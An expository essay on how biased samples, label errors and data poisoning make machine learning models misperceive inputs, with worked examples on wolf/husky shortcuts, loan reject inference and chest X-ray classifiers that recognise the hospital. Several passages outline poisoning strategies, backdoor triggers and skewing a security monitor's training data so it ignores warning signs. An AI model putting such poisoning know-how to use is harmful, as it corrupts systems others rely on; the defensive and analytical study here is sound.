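# Data Poisoning and Biased Sample Selection as Causes of Misperception in Machine Learning Systems

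## How training data shape what a model takes its inputs to be

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. To make a program that tells wolves from huskies, engineers collect photographs, label each one with the animal it shows, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule connecting photographs with labels. The resulting program, called a model, applies that rule to unlabeled photographs. It can misread a clear photograph if the photographs it learned from were a lopsided sample, some labels were wrong, or someone planted pictures in the collection on purpose. Statisticians have long studied lopsided samples as sample selection bias, and security researchers study planted examples as data poisoning. Label errors are the subject of a separate literature.

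### Training and testing

In supervised learning, the kind of training just described, each example pairs an input x with a label y, the answer that the model should give. A loss function ℓ turns each wrong answer into a number, and training adjusts the model's internal settings θ to make the average over all n examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The average loss counts every example equally, so it depends heavily on common kinds of pictures and hardly at all on rare ones. The formula also has no term for why a label belongs to an input. A rule that correctly labels pictures of animals from the background has the same low loss as one that correctly labels them from the animal.

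Developers train large language models this way in stages. In pretraining, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, so the labels come from the text itself and nobody checks them one by one. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. Developers now get much of their progress from this later work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report. Many organisations fine-tune someone else's pretrained model for their own task. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this reliance leaves them more exposed to attack.

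Before deployment, developers test the model on examples it was not trained on. They usually use a held-out test, whose examples are a random part of the original collection, set aside for this purpose. An external test uses examples from a source that supplied no training data. It costs more because someone has to gather and label a second collection.

### Misperception and tampering

Misperception occurs when a model misreads a genuine input because of what it learned or the records it relies on, as when it labels an unaltered photograph of a husky "wolf". In evasion, an attacker instead alters the photograph at deployment, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model's answer changes. The model may have learned from flawless data. Backdoors involve both training and the input, since the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later triggers it with a feature of the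 input.

Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force devised the loop of observe, orient, decide and act (OODA) to describe how fighter pilots make decisions against an opponent. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published in Schneier on Security in October 2025, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier applied it to AI agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. They place sensor spoofing and adversarial examples at "observe", where the attacker corrupts the inputs, and poisoned training data at "orient", where the system interprets them. They note that an attacker can poison the data and exploit the result years later.

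An opponent who jams a pilot's radar interferes with observation. If the pilot had instead learned aircraft types from a manual with two captions swapped, his radar and eyes would work, but he would mistake a friend for an enemy. Raghavan and Schneier place data poisoning by attackers at "orient". Biased selection and honest labelling errors belong there too, because a printer's mistake in the manual does the same harm as a forgery. Raghavan and Schneier place fine-tuning attacks at "decide", which seems less apt for a recognition model, because its fine-tuning data change what it takes an input to be.

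### Three faults in notation

Let P(x, y) stand for how often each input and true label occur together in the place where the model will work.

Under selection bias, some examples never reach the learner. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use a variable s that equals 1 if an example enters the training set and 0 if it does not. The learner receives examples from P(x, y | s = 1), while the error that matters is still the average over P(x, y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

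P(x, y | s = 1) = P(x, y) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

Anything that makes an example more likely to be selected raises its share of the training set in proportion. Someone who knew the selection probabilities could correct the resulting bias with importance weights, as long as no probability was zero.

With label error, the recorded label ỹ in the training set differs from the true label y with some probability, P(ỹ | x, y). Much of the research makes the simplifying assumption, stated in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. The harm from these errors depends largely on whether something like this holds. If a clerk flips wolf and husky labels at random with probability η, and a fraction p of the animals with a certain look are wolves, the fraction recorded as wolves is η + (1 − 2η)p.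 For η below one half, this fraction is above one half exactly when p is, so the most common label for each look stays correct. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states the general point that symmetric noise does not move the decision boundary. The errors may still harm a model trained on few examples, since it can memorise them. Errors concentrated in one place, however, can make the most common label wrong. This happens if annotators call wolves "dogs" more often than "wolves", an example in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), and more data from the same annotators will not correct it. Misattribution, which attaches data to the wrong source, object, place or time, can do the same kind of damage.

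Under data poisoning, an adversary chooses m of the n examples. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) lets the adversary add, replace, relabel or remove examples within a fixed budget. Relabelling introduces deliberate label error, and removal is a deliberate form of sample selection. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) allow their attacker only to add examples, because anyone who opens an account can contribute to a system that trains on user data, whereas altering stored data requires a break-in. Their results show that the damage an attacker can do depends on more than the share m/n. Additions equal to 3% of a set of film reviews raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23%, but on two image datasets, additions of 30% left the error at 4% or less when the defender knew the true centre of each class and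 discarded distant points.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Suppose a collection holds 500 pictures labeled "wolf" and 500 labeled "husky". The animal stands on snow in 95% of the wolf pictures and 5% of the husky pictures.

| Background | Recorded as wolf | Recorded as husky |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 475 | 25 |
| No snow | 25 | 475 |

The rule "snow means wolf" gives the recorded answer for 950 of the 1,000 pictures, and it will also score about 95% on a held-out test from the same collection. In a place where wolves and huskies are equally common and snow has no connection with the animal, the rule is right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because half of the pictures with snow show wolves and half of those without snow show huskies.

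Whether training settles on snow, even though the animal is in the picture, depends on how hard the animal is to recognise. Suppose that shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that shape and snow err independently. The snow rule then has the lower error on the training set, 5% against 10%. Even a learner that combines the two cues perfectly follows the snow when they conflict. For an animal on snow with the shape of a husky, the odds from the training data are 19 to 9 in favour of "wolf", or about 68%. The combined rule therefore gives the same answers as the snow rule, and its accuracy also drops to 50% in the new place, where shape alone would still be right 90% of the time. If shape were 99% reliable, training would favour shape instead.

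Snow in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. The background is also a shortcut in *Waterbirds*, a standard image set in which land or water backgrounds correlate with the kind of bird. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a stronger correlation between a shortcut and the label made the shortcut easier to learn.

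The animals in this example come from an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), but the numbers above do not. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 hand-picked pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model to work in the real world, but only three did after seeing which parts of each image had driven the prediction. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The researchers built the model to fail, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such failures occur, but it shows that informed people can look at a broken model's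 outputs and miss the fault.

The counts in the table could have arisen in several ways.

Uneven selection is the most innocent way for training data to make a model misperceive its inputs. Suppose there are 2,000 photographs of wolves and huskies, 500 of each animal on snow and 500 of each off it. The wolf pictures come from winter expeditions and the husky pictures from people's gardens, so the collection includes 475 of the wolves on snow but only 25 of those off it, with the numbers reversed for huskies. Every picture is real and every label is correct. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the general point that selection changes how often features and labels occur together, but not the features or labels themselves.

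Careless labelling can produce the same table from a fair sample. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, 250 for each combination of animal and background, a hurried annotator might go mostly by the background and label 225 of the huskies on snow as wolves and 225 of the wolves off snow as huskies. The recorded counts would then be 475 wolves and 25 huskies on snow, and 25 wolves and 475 huskies off snow. If the same 45% of labels had been flipped at random, the most common label for each combination would still be correct. Because this annotator's errors depend on the background, a model trained on his labels will learn to classify by background too.

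Starting from the same fair sample, an adversary could deliberately change those 450 labels or replace the 450 pictures with wolves on snow and huskies on bare ground. If he can only add pictures to an honest sample of 100, with 25 of each combination of animal and background, he might contribute 450 wolves on snow and 450 huskies on bare ground, all genuine photographs with correct labels. These attacks need large shares of the data because honest pictures often contain snow and so provide counterexamples to the false rule. An attacker needs far fewer pictures if he picks a feature that honest pictures lack, as backdoor attacks do with their triggers.

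### Why a held-out test misses the fault

A random split puts the same proportions and the same labelling mistakes into the training and test sets. The hurried annotator's labels are wrong for 45% of the held-out pictures too, so a model that recognised every animal correctly would score 55% on the test, while the snow rule would score 95%. Under uneven selection, the labels are right and a perfect model would score 100%, but the snow rule still scores higher than the shape rule, which scores 90%, so a developer who chooses between the two rules by test score will choose the snow rule.

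More held-out data from the same distribution cannot show which of several equally accurate rules a model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. A model can solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position, because position matched category in both the training and the test images. A plain neural network learned to use position, and only images in which position no longer matched category would have revealed this.

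The same gap appears in real datasets. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper with the huskies, also describes a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The training posts came from an old newsgroup archive, where message headers and author names reveal the topic. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages from outside the archive. Removing many such features and retraining lowered the held-out score to 88.6% and raised the external score to 69.0%, so choosing between the models by held-out score would have favored the one that did worse on the external pages. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) helps explain this reversal by proving that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

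A popular corpus of fake and real news has a similar defect on a larger scale. Its 21,417 real articles all came from a single newswire, and its 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a model can infer the label from house style. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, removed the topic tags, the agency's name and thousands of duplicates, and a simple word-frequency classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Deleting the 1,000 most telling words lowered the score only to 0.93. On LIAR, a collection of political claims, none of three models trained on the news corpus ranked false statements above true ones much better than chance. Some of that drop may come from the change of genre, since LIAR consists of short claims and the corpus of whole articles. A milder test used different topics from the same corpus for training and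 testing. The simple classifier lost 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, and a much larger language model lost 12.9, although validation scores had been near 1.

Verma expresses the problem as the difference between a model's error rate under the benchmark's distribution and its error rate under the deployment distribution. A held-out test estimates the first. The two rates agree only to the extent that the distributions do, and a bigger model or more data from the same source doesn't remove the difference. A test on data from another source reveals a shortcut only if that source lacks the same correlation. For example, a model that identifies wolves by the snow around them would also do well on a second archive of wolf photographs from winter expeditions.

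Faults in the training data can also weaken other safeguards. In the poisoning experiments, the defender who held the error to 4% knew the true class centres, which no real defender does. When Steinhardt and colleagues had the defender estimate the centres from the poisoned data, additions of 30% shifted the estimates enough to let stronger attacks past the filter, and error on one image set of handwritten digits rose to 40%.

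### Accident or attack

Security catalogues treat biased selection as a form of poisoning. *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in the D3FEND catalogue of the American non-profit MITRE, lists "label flipping and biased sampling" among the variants of data poisoning. The wording comes from the Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), which concerns attacks on space missions. A companion entry, *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, describes how an attacker can use biased sampling against security monitors by keeping rare but critical warning signs out of the training data, so that the detector learns to ignore them. NIST excludes accidental flaws from its taxonomy. These documents would therefore cover an image archive with too few wolves off snow only if someone had skewed it deliberately, although the resulting model would be the same either way.

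The Aerospace Corporation recommends statistical checks before training to catch inputs that deviate from the expected distribution. These checks will catch little when each planted picture is an ordinary photograph of a wolf on snow. Relabelling a sample by hand would expose a hurried annotator's mistakes, but it would find nothing wrong in the lopsided archive or the planted photographs, because every label there is correct. Comparing the archive and the planted photographs with the range of wolf pictures in the world would show that both are lopsided. To tell one from the other, an investigator needs provenance, the record of where each picture came from, when, and what anyone did to it.

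## Loan applicants whose repayment is known only if they were accepted

A lender knows repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepted, but the scorecard it trains on those outcomes (the model that predicts who will default) is used to assess everyone who applies. The lender cannot collect the missing outcomes the way an engineer can take more photographs of wolves without snow, because the applicants it rejected never had a loan to repay.

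A scorecard trained only on accepted applicants usually underestimates risk. Suppose loan officers accept people with low incomes only when they have some other reason for confidence, such as a letter from an employer, which isn't recorded in the database. These borrowers repay fairly well, so the scorecard learns that a low income carries little risk. It then rates an honest application from a low earner without such a letter as safe. Retraining may not help, since each scorecard determines whose outcomes the next one can learn from. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated this loop over 500 rounds of applications. On one feature, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1, although that range included the most common values in the population.

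### Weighting the accepted applicants

Let x stand for an applicant's recorded features, y for repayment or default, and s = 1 for acceptance. Rearranging the earlier formula for selection bias gives the whole population in terms of the accepted loans:

P(x, y) = P(x, y | s = 1) · P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

The lender cannot use this formula as it stands, because P(s = 1 | x, y) depends on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. If acceptance depends only on recorded features, however, y drops out of that probability. The fraction then becomes a weight that the lender can estimate from the application files alone:

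w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x)

With these weights, the average loss over accepted loans has the same expected value as the plain average over all applicants:

E[w(x) · ℓ(θ; x, y) | s = 1] = Σ w(x) · ℓ(θ; x, y) · P(x, y | s = 1) = Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) · P(x, y) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits this theorem to Bianca Zadrozny, who published it in 2004.

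The derivation requires two conditions. First, every kind of applicant must have some chance of acceptance, because the weight is calculated by dividing by that chance. Second, acceptance must depend only on recorded features. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when the second condition holds and "missing not at random" when it fails.

Lenders tend to break one condition or the other. An automated lender with a fixed cutoff decides on recorded features alone, but gives applicants below the cutoff no chance of acceptance. Loan officers with discretion give more kinds of applicants a chance, but they also use unrecorded information. Kozodoi and colleagues mention officers who reject an applicant because of a court judgment that the scorecard doesn't take into account. The condition that decisions depend only on recorded features can also fail when a privacy law forces a lender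 to delete a feature that its earlier scorecards used.

### What the weights can and cannot correct

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half with strong files and half with weak ones.

| File | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Weak | 500 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

The raw default rate is 40 out of 500, or 8%. With the weights, the 400 strong loans count as 250 and the 100 weak loans also count as 250, which restores the proportions among applicants. The estimate rises to 12.5%, halfway between the 5% rate for strong loans and the 20% rate for weak ones. This is correct if rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same kind of file.

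Now suppose the officers had relevant information that isn't in the table, and 35% of the weak applicants they rejected would have defaulted. That adds 140 defaults to the 20 among accepted weak applicants. With 25 defaults among the 500 strong applicants, the true default rate is 185 out of 1,000, or 18.5%. The table stays the same, so the weights still give 12.5%, and the lender cannot tell from the table which case it is in.

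Some weights would give 18.5%. The officers accepted 20 of the 160 weak applicants who would default and 80 of the 340 who would repay, so a defaulted loan to a weak applicant should count as 4 and a repaid one as about 2.1. But the lender could calculate these weights only if it already knew how many rejected applicants would have defaulted.

Even valid weights may not change a scorecard much. A model with separate default rates for strong and weak files will learn 5% and 20% with or without weights, because weighting changes how much each kind of applicant counts, not the default rate within each kind. Weights matter in training when the model is too simple to fit every kind of applicant, and in testing whenever the lender wants an average over everyone who applies.

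### Errors in the weights

Large weights make the estimate more sensitive to chance. If the officers had accepted only 5 weak applicants, one default more or less would have moved the estimate for the whole population by ten percentage points. Kimura and Hino describe two common ways to make the weights less extreme. The first raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls the weights closer together. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example is 10%. The second blends the population's distribution into the denominator of each weight, which caps every weight at 1/λ. Both methods make the estimate steadier but leave in some of the original bias.

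The lender also has to estimate the acceptance probabilities. With two kinds of file this is a matter of counting, but real applications have so many features that almost every file is unique, and the lender has to group similar ones first. Cortes and colleagues worked out how much harm errors in these estimates can do, for a family of learning algorithms that includes support vector machines. They compared a model trained with perfect weights with one trained with estimated weights. Up to constants, the difference between their error rates is at most

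B² · √(log m′ / n₀)

Here B is the largest value of 1 / P(s = 1 | x) in the training set, m′ is the number of distinct kinds of example in it, and n₀ is the number of times the rarest of those kinds appears among all applicants. More applications of a common kind therefore don't tighten the bound. If the lowest acceptance rate falls from 20% to 10%, B doubles and the bound becomes four times as large.

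They also tested the correction on nine regression datasets, from which they removed examples by a rule that depended only on the features. Perfect weights lowered the error on all nine. Weights estimated from groups of similar examples did too, though usually by less. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the average features of the sample match those of the population, raised the error on four of the nine. The tests favoured weighting, because the second condition held by design and the researchers tried ten random selection rules for each dataset and kept the one under which perfect weights helped most.

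More data of the same kind would not have helped the lender in the example. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, argue that no method can have statistical guarantees unless its user knows something about how the data were selected. Their method combines several biased samples. The user must know the selection rule for each sample, and the samples must overlap and together cover the population. A lender with two loan products might be able to use this method if it accepted some applicants for each product whom it refused for the other, and had kept both sets of rules.

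### Weights in large neural networks

Even correct weights on the training examples may have little lasting effect on a large neural network. Weights influence which examples a small model gets wrong, because it cannot fit them all. But a large network can fit every training example, and once it does, it has no errors left to trade off against each other.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images that the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on about 82% of test labels, while networks that differed only in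 their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which may explain why it is higher. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored part of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one class from the training set, the predictions did shift towards the other class, and weighting failed to shift them back. The lender could likewise drop 300 of its 400 strong loans at random. The remaining 100 strong and 100 weak loans would have the right proportions and a default rate of about 12.5%, but the lender would lose 60% of its data.

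Later work supports the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect fades as training goes on, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), had consistent results. It is less clear how much this matters to lenders. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes instead of using selection probabilities, and they trained for far longer than many developers do. One language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes over the data needed more than 100 before the effect of the most extreme weights settled. Many scorecards are also not neural networks. The result is probably a bigger concern for people who train large networks with extra weight on whichever subgroup the model serves worst.

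### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to deal with outcomes that are missing not at random in 1979. His model has one equation for acceptance and one for the outcome:

s = 1 if γ·z + u > 0

y = β·x + ε

In these equations, z and x are the recorded features that bear on acceptance and on the outcome, while u and ε stand for everything unrecorded. The outcome y is a quantity such as the share of the loan that the borrower repays. Heckman assumed that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with some correlation ρ. If officers use unrecorded information that really does predict repayment, ρ is positive, and accepted applicants repay better than their files suggest:

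E[y | x, z, s = 1] = β·x + ρσ · φ(γ·z) / Φ(γ·z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ε, u has a standard deviation of 1, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The lender first estimates γ from all its applications, both accepted and rejected. It then computes the ratio φ/Φ for each accepted applicant and adds it to the outcome regression as a feature. The ratio is the average unrecorded favour among accepted applicants of that kind. With the acceptance rates in the example, it is 0.35 for strong files and 1.40 for weak ones, because an applicant with a weak file needed much more unrecorded favour to be accepted.

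For outcomes with only two values, such as default and repayment, Meng and Schmidt published a related model in 1985, the bivariate probit. The lender in the example knows two acceptance rates and two default rates, but the model has five unknowns, one for each of those rates and ρ. To find ρ, the lender needs something that affects acceptance but not repayment. Suppose the lender assigns files at random to two officers, one who accepts 10% of weak files and one who accepts 30%. If the lenient officer's weak borrowers default more often, the officers must be using unrecorded information that predicts default, and the lender can estimate ρ from the size of the difference. Without something like this, any estimate of ρ depends on the assumption that the unrecorded factors follow a normal distribution, which the lender cannot check for the people it rejected.

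### Tests on loans granted at random

Credit analysts use reject inference to fill in the missing outcomes. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on accepted loans and labels a rejected applicant a defaulter only if the predicted risk is above a threshold. Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns defaults at random within each band, at a rate the analyst can set higher than the rate among accepted loans.

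Most studies have tested these methods on accepted loans, which are themselves a biased sample. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, an online lender, covering 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, each with 2,409 features. Monedo had accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047 in the ordinary way, and had approved the other 1,967 at random. An earlier study of the same data, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), describes this last group as customers who received a loan without scoring. The label again depends on a definition, since the researchers counted three consecutive months of missed payments as a default. By that definition, 39% of the ordinary accepted borrowers defaulted, compared with 66% of the random sample.

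The two rates allow a rough estimate for the people Monedo turned away. The researchers put its historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40%. If so, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. (The mix of files in the dataset cannot be the lender's real mix. It contains about 69% accepted applications, and at that rate more than 100% of the rejected applicants would have had to default.)

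The researchers trained a scorecard with each method and tested it on the random sample. In the table, AUC is the probability that the scorecard gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer. The last column gives the default rate among the best-scoring applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among best-scoring applicants |
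|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Importance weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Importance weighting lowered the default rate by less than half a percentage point. The last method in the table, which performed best, is the researchers' own. It first excludes the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because a model trained on accepted loans is least reliable for them, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then scores the remaining applicants and labels only those with the most extreme scores, marking more as defaulters than as repayers. A stronger model trains on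 the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats until the results stop improving. Even this method recovered only about a quarter of the loss due to selection in the researchers' simulations, and they describe the potential of reject inference as modest. Some caution about the method seems wise, because three of the five researchers worked for the lender Monedo at the time and nobody has yet reported the same gains at another lender.

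The Heckman models did poorly on these data, perhaps because Monedo's approvals were fully automatic and left little room for unrecorded information to influence decisions. The researchers tested this on simulated loans by hiding one feature from the scorecard and letting it override a growing share of decisions. Heckman's model outperformed their own once overrides exceeded roughly 20%. Below that, it could do much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. A lender would therefore need to know how its officers decide before choosing between the methods.

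### Testing the scorecard

Selection did more damage to testing than to training. In the simulations, testing on held-out accepted loans gave an estimated default rate of about 1.4% among the best-scoring applicants, but the true rate was about 21%. On Monedo's data, the AUC estimate from the same kind of test was off by 0.123 on average, and weighting the test loans did not reduce the error, which was then 0.128.

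Kozodoi and colleagues reduced it to 0.011 with a method they call Bayesian evaluation. They add the rejected applicants to the test set and draw an outcome for each at random, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard. They then compute the performance of the scorecard being tested, repeat the draw many times and average the results. Errors in the earlier scorecard carry over into the estimate. If that scorecard gave rejected weak applicants a 20% default probability, the lender in the example would again get 12.5%. In the simulations, however, even a poor guess about the rejected applicants gave a better estimate than leaving them out.

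Testing is easier where a developer can get the missing labels. In *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020) updated outdated test sets using the same weights and a second model that predicts where the tested model will fail. They needed 80 to 100% fewer new labels to reach a given accuracy. One of their datasets covered credit card defaults, and they could look up the outcome of any case they chose, but a lender can find out whether a rejected applicant would repay only by granting the loan.

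### The price of a random sample

Random acceptance satisfies both conditions. If a lender gives everyone below its cutoff a 2% chance in a lottery, no acceptance probability is zero, and the lottery cannot depend on anything unrecorded. Each loan granted this way represents 50 applicants. In the example, the lender could lend to 100 of its 400 rejected weak applicants at random. About 20 would default if they resembled the accepted ones, and about 35 if the officers had been right. Chance would typically change either number by only four or five, so the lender could probably tell the two cases apart.

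Kozodoi and colleagues did not estimate the cost of Monedo's random sample, but the assumptions behind their profit estimates allow a rough calculation. They assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, and in their main example a lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. At a default rate of 66%, the random loans would lose about $80 each on average, or about $158,000 for all 1,967. This is probably too high, because on the same assumptions Monedo's ordinary loans would have lost about $21 each on average. Its real terms must have been better, or it could not have stayed in business for long.

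The researchers estimated that Bayesian evaluation would earn a lender an extra $29.27 per loan by helping it choose how many applicants to accept, compared with $2.97 from their training method. The first figure seems inconsistent with their statement that the gain is at most 5.67 percentage points of the amount lent, or about $21. If a random sample is worth as much as Bayesian evaluation, it would pay for itself after between 5,400 and 7,400 ordinary loans, a small number for a lender with nearly 40,000 accepted loans in a single dataset. A smaller sample of 200 random loans would be enough for a first check. It would cost about $16,000 and estimate the default rate to within about seven percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 66% from 39%.

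The case for a small random sample therefore looks strong for a lender of small sums. It is weaker for mortgages, where each default costs far more and outcomes take years to appear. The calculation also leaves out the harm to borrowers, some of whom would end up with debts they cannot pay. A few hundred loans are too few to train a model with thousands of features, so they are mainly useful for testing, where the errors were largest.

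### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* page summarises that article as requiring high-quality datasets that are relevant, representative and free of errors. The article's own wording, quoted in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, is less strict. It requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, extends these standards to the labels.

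A file of accepted loans is unlikely to be representative of everyone who applies. The Act doesn't say how to deal with this, but Article 10(2) requires providers to examine their data for biases that may harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs (2024 text, from Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*). A scorecard fits that description closely when it determines which applicants' repayment data will be available to build the next one. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and say how they can address them. A random sample would be one way to do so, and a documented method of reject inference might be another.

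Article 15(5), as adopted in 2024, covers deliberate tampering. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attacks on their training data. A lender would therefore have to guard against both fraudsters who plant false repayment records and the effects of its own acceptance policy.

These duties do not yet apply to scorecards. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which is dated 8 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

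## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognise the hospital

Pneumonia usually appears on a chest X-ray as a pale patch in the lung. By 2017, neural networks could detect it well enough for developers to compare them with radiologists, but the test images came from the same hospitals as the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues described what they believed was the first test of such networks at other hospitals.

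The study used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label was "pneumonia" for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while everyone in the Indiana set was an outpatient. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also contributed to the difference, because it counted pneumonia even if a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

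The researchers trained three networks, one on each of the two larger collections and one on both together. The table gives each network's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
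| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer who had only the pooled test would have reported a score of 0.931. But on images from either hospital alone, the network did about as well as one trained at that hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

The network could identify the hospital from the image. When the researchers trained another network to identify the source, it was right for all but 12 of 22,062 NIH images, all but 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with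 at least 95% certainty.

The network trained on pooled data scored higher in Indiana than either of the others, although the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the difference may be due to chance. The harm was that the pooled test led people to expect too much of the network. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

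### Why pooling rewards recognising the hospital

Let h stand for the hospital, e for what the lungs look like, and y = 1 for pneumonia. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease as a product:

P(y=1 | e, h) / P(y=0 | e, h) = [P(y=1 | h) / P(y=0 | h)] × [P(e | y=1) / P(e | y=0)]

The first factor on the right side of the equation is the odds of pneumonia at that hospital before anyone looks at the lungs. These odds are about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of more than 40. A network can therefore lower its training loss substantially by learning to tell the hospitals apart, without learning anything about lungs. Clues to the hospital are also easier to find than a faint patch of pneumonia.

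The hospital can also affect a patient's ranking more than the lungs do. Suppose an NIH patient has a patch that is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The patient's odds of pneumonia rise to 0.12, a probability of 11%. A Mount Sinai patient whose lungs have an appearance three times as common in people without pneumonia as in people with it still has a probability of 15%, and ranks higher. This ranking is correct for the pooled collection, and a network that ignored the hospital would have a higher loss.

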